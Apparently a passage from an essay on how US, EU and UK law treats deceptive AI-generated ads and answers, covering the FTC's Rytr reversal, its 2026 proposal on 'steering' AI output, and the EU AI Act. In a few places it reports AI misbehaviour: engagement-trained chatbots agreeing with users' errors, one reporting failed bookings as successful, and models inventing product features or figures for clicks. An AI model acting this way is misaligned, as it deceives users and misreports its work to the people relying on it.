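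Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, then commissioners in the minority, dissented. The outgoing majority made the order final on December 16, 2024, but the FTC set it aside by a 2–0 vote on December 22, 2025, with Ferguson as chairman. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, calls this the first FTC action to carry out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for a review of FTC orders that unduly burden AI innovation. Rytr agreed to the change but had not petitioned for it, and Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* describes such a step as extremely rare.

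The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which the "means and instrumentalities" theory may apply and explains why the complaint fit none of them.

| When a supplier is liable | What the FTC found missing in 2025 |
|---|---|
| It gives sellers deceptive marketing material | Any allegation that Rytr itself created such material, or that a false review was created and used |
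| Its product is inherently deceptive | The complaint acknowledged a legitimate use, drafting a review for the customer to edit |
| It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive | Some users generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of unlawful use or that anyone published the reviews |

The unfairness charge required a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. The FTC found that the complaint did not adequately allege such an injury. It also adopted the argument from Ferguson's dissent that the theory against Rytr would apply equally to makers of pencils, printers and billboards, since people can use any of these to create a false ad.

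There is a reasonable case for the original action. A customer who wants to describe a real experience rarely needs a thousand reviews, and the FTC asserted in its complaint that the service had little or no legitimate use. The comparison with pencils is also weak, because a pencil does not add details about a product that its owner has never tried. If the FTC must find a published fake before it can act, it may miss many, because review sites do not show which tool generated a review.

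Still, the FTC had Rytr's records and did not identify any false review that reached the public. The ban also stopped customers from using the service to draft honest reviews. I think the dissenters were right that the evidence was too weak to justify the ban. A narrower order might have required the tool to use only details the customer supplied.

The 2025 decision is less convincing about authorship. The FTC said that Rytr had not created deceptive material, although Rytr's model wrote the reviews. If the customer counts as the author of everything a tool writes, the first row of the table would almost never apply to a text generator. That row could cover a platform that adds "fully waterproof" to an accurate ad if toolmakers count as authors of the false details their tools supply. No court has decided which reading is correct, and later commissioners could return to the earlier view.

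The developer of a general-purpose model is fairly safe under the 2025 reasoning, because its product has many honest uses. A company that trains an ad writer on clicks and finds in its own tests that the model invents product features is more exposed, since it then has reason to know what will happen. This gives companies an incentive not to test, though a limited one, because "reason to know" can also come from customers' complaints or published research.

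Fake reviews are still illegal after the Rytr decision. Since October 2024, a separate FTC rule has banned businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews and testimonials by people who do not exist, including AI-generated ones. An advertiser that ran "Finally found a bag I can trust!" as a customer's opinion could face civil penalties if the customer did not exist.

### The proposal on steering AI answers

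The FTC narrowed its theory against toolmakers, then proposed a new one on July 1, 2026. Its proposed policy statement concerns AI companies that "steer" their systems' output away from what users expect. In a press release, the FTC (2026) describes the main concern as companies distorting answers to serve undisclosed ideological objectives. President Trump had ordered such a statement in December 2025.

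The law firm ZwillGen sets out the reasoning. AI companies tell consumers, openly and through the nature of the product, that their systems aim for the best output that current technology and resources allow. Consumers rely on this and mostly accept answers without checking them. A company that deliberately aims for something else without disclosing it may therefore deceive them. State laws that require companies to aim for something else would conflict with federal law and so have no effect.

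The FTC's example is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their systems. In the FTC's view, a company that altered its model's answers to avoid that liability could be deceiving users, even though it was trying to obey state law. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the proposal treats hallucinations differently because errors caused by technical limitations generally do not raise the same concerns. A company can also avoid deception by disclosing its other objectives prominently enough to change what users expect.

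Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, supports part of the proposal, agreeing that AI products are not exempt from the FTC Act and that the FTC can act when a company makes an explicit, testable and false claim about its AI. But Sayyed opposes inferring a promise of accuracy that the company never made, and doubts that the statement can override state law. The distinction between explicit and implied claims is sensible because a court can compare "our model is 95% accurate" with test results, whereas an implied promise to give the "best" answer is hard to test when people disagree about which answer is best.

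Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), argue that a model has no "unaltered" state to steer away from, because developers choose the training data, examples and rewards, and every answer reflects those choices. The groups also question the FTC's authority and warn that its proposed policy statement would pressure developers over what their systems may say. In EFF's summary, *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object that government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth".

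In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, an article for the technology site Techdirt, Fentonmiller (2026) criticizes the proposal for not identifying a single false ad or deceived consumer. Fentonmiller adds that it ignores Supreme Court decisions on free speech, including *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which gave video games full protection even though companies sell them for profit.

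The FTC has a reasonable answer to the argument about baselines. Its test compares a company's objective with what users have been led to expect, so it does not need an unmodified model for comparison. If a company advertises a neutral shopping assistant but secretly trains it to favour one brand, the company has misled users regardless of how the model behaved before. The critics' argument is stronger when the objective is political, because the FTC would then have to decide which answers to disputed questions count as accurate.

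The FTC published its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on July 7, and the comment period ended on July 31. The statement was still a proposal at the end of August, and no final version seems to have followed by early December. Even a final version would only explain how the FTC reads the law.

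### Would it reach a chatbot trained for engagement?

The FTC wrote the proposal with ideology in mind, but its reasoning also covers other objectives. The published extract from its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) refers to a company "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect". Keeping people in a conversation to show them more ads is such an objective. The law firm ZwillGen quotes another passage about a company that deliberately produces a "worse output in service of another objective". Another law firm, Steptoe (2026), advises companies to compare their public claims about accuracy with what they train their models to optimize.

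Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as a source of reliable answers, trains it to keep users longer, and finds that the chatbot has begun to agree with users' mistakes. Users expected accuracy, and the company did not disclose that it was aiming for something else. On its face, the proposal covers this case.

The company could reply that it never intended the false answers. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the FTC is concerned with intentional steering by design, not with ordinary hallucinations. Engagement training falls between the two, because the company chooses the reward deliberately but not the resulting errors. For example, the chatbot in the experiment by Williams and colleagues learned to report failed bookings as successful. I expect the company's defence to weaken if it measured the problem and kept the reward anyway. A company that used engagement in good faith as an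 imperfect measure of usefulness would be harder to accuse of deception.

Under the proposal, as the law firm BCLP explains, a company can make it unreasonable for consumers to believe that a system pursues a certain objective. An "Ad" label makes it unreasonable to believe that the text is meant as impartial advice. The backpack company therefore need not mention that a rival's bag is better, and training its ad writer to sell is not deceptive in itself. But the label doesn't excuse a false claim, such as an invented waterproof coating, because readers who expect an ad to be one-sided still don't expect it to make up product features.

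Ads inside chatbots are harder to classify. Some shoppers may take the answers to Amazon's sponsored prompts for neutral advice. The FTC's 2015 policy on deceptively formatted ads already covers ads that consumers don't recognize as ads. It seems a safer basis for a case than the new proposal, because the FTC would only have to show that people mistook an ad for something else.

### Enforcement in the EU and the UK

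The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices applies to traders and to anyone acting on their behalf, so an advertising agency can be responsible along with its client. National authorities enforce it. When they act together against an infringement that affects several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in those countries.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, shields a platform from liability for material its users supply if the platform does not know the material is illegal and removes it promptly once it finds out. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held under an earlier version of this rule that a marketplace plays an active role when it promotes sellers' offers or helps to optimize their presentation. It then loses this protection for those offers. A platform that writes the offer is surely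 at least as active, although the court does not seem to have ruled on generated ads.

The EU's AI Act has also banned some deceptive AI systems since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

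The ban requires significant harm, which excludes most misleading ads. An ad for a leaky $45 bag would hardly qualify, but a system that persuaded cancer patients to replace treatment with a supplement might. The Act's introductory text adds that common and legitimate practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with other law. The word "purposefully" could be hard to apply when a model becomes deceptive through training for clicks. But the ban also covers a harmful "effect", so a company could not rely only on having had no deceptive objective.

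The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, meant to deal with problems such as manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalization. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled the proposal for the fourth quarter. The existing directive will govern misleading generated ads at least until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide, without first going to court, that a company has broken consumer law and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Most complaints about individual ads go to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), a body funded by the advertising industry. Its code places the main responsibility on the advertiser, but agencies and publishers also accept a duty to comply. The ASA applies the same rules however an advertiser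 produced an ad. It can have an ad withdrawn and publish its ruling but cannot impose a fine, so it refers persistent offenders to other authorities.

### Political messages, posts and free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects advertising less than other speech. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court set out a test for restrictions on commercial speech. The government may ban commercial speech that is misleading or concerns unlawful activity, because the Constitution does not protect it. To restrict other commercial speech, the government needs a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest without being more extensive than necessary.

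The "fully waterproof" ad fails at the first step, as did Kraft's ads about milk, even though each sentence in Kraft's ads was true. The Constitution still limits what the FTC can require of an advertiser. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld the finding that a juice company's health claims were misleading. But it let the FTC require only one clinical trial, not two, before the company made any future claim about treating or preventing disease. If an ad is only potentially misleading, the Supreme Court has generally preferred added explanations to a complete ban.

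Political speech has much stronger protection than commercial advertising. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. In 2016, a federal appeals court relied on that decision to strike down Ohio's ban on false statements in election campaigns. The main reason for this protection is that officials who could punish campaign lies would be judging their own opponents. The FTC Act also covers only practices in commerce, not attempts to win votes. A candidate can still sue for defamation over a damaging lie, and other laws cover fraudulent fundraising.

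Europe also keeps most political messages out of advertising law. The EU's directive covers only commercial practices towards consumers. A separate EU regulation, which has applied since October 2025, requires labels on political ads and restricts how advertisers target them, but it does not require the ads to be true. In the UK, the ASA's code exempts ads whose main purpose is to influence voters.

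Ordinary posts fall outside advertising law unless they promote something commercially. A company's post about its own backpack is an ad. So is a recommendation that the company paid for, and the FTC expects the person who posts it to disclose the payment. A news headline is usually not an ad, even if the publisher earns money from every click. Some cases are hard to classify. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court treated Nike's public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories as commercial speech, because Nike was addressing customers about its own business.

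When a model learns to invent facts for clicks, the rules that apply therefore depend on what it writes. In the Stanford experiment, the clearest increase in invented figures was in Qwen's social media posts about news articles. If a company published those posts to attract readers and wasn't selling anything in them, the FTC's rules on deceptive advertising probably wouldn't apply.
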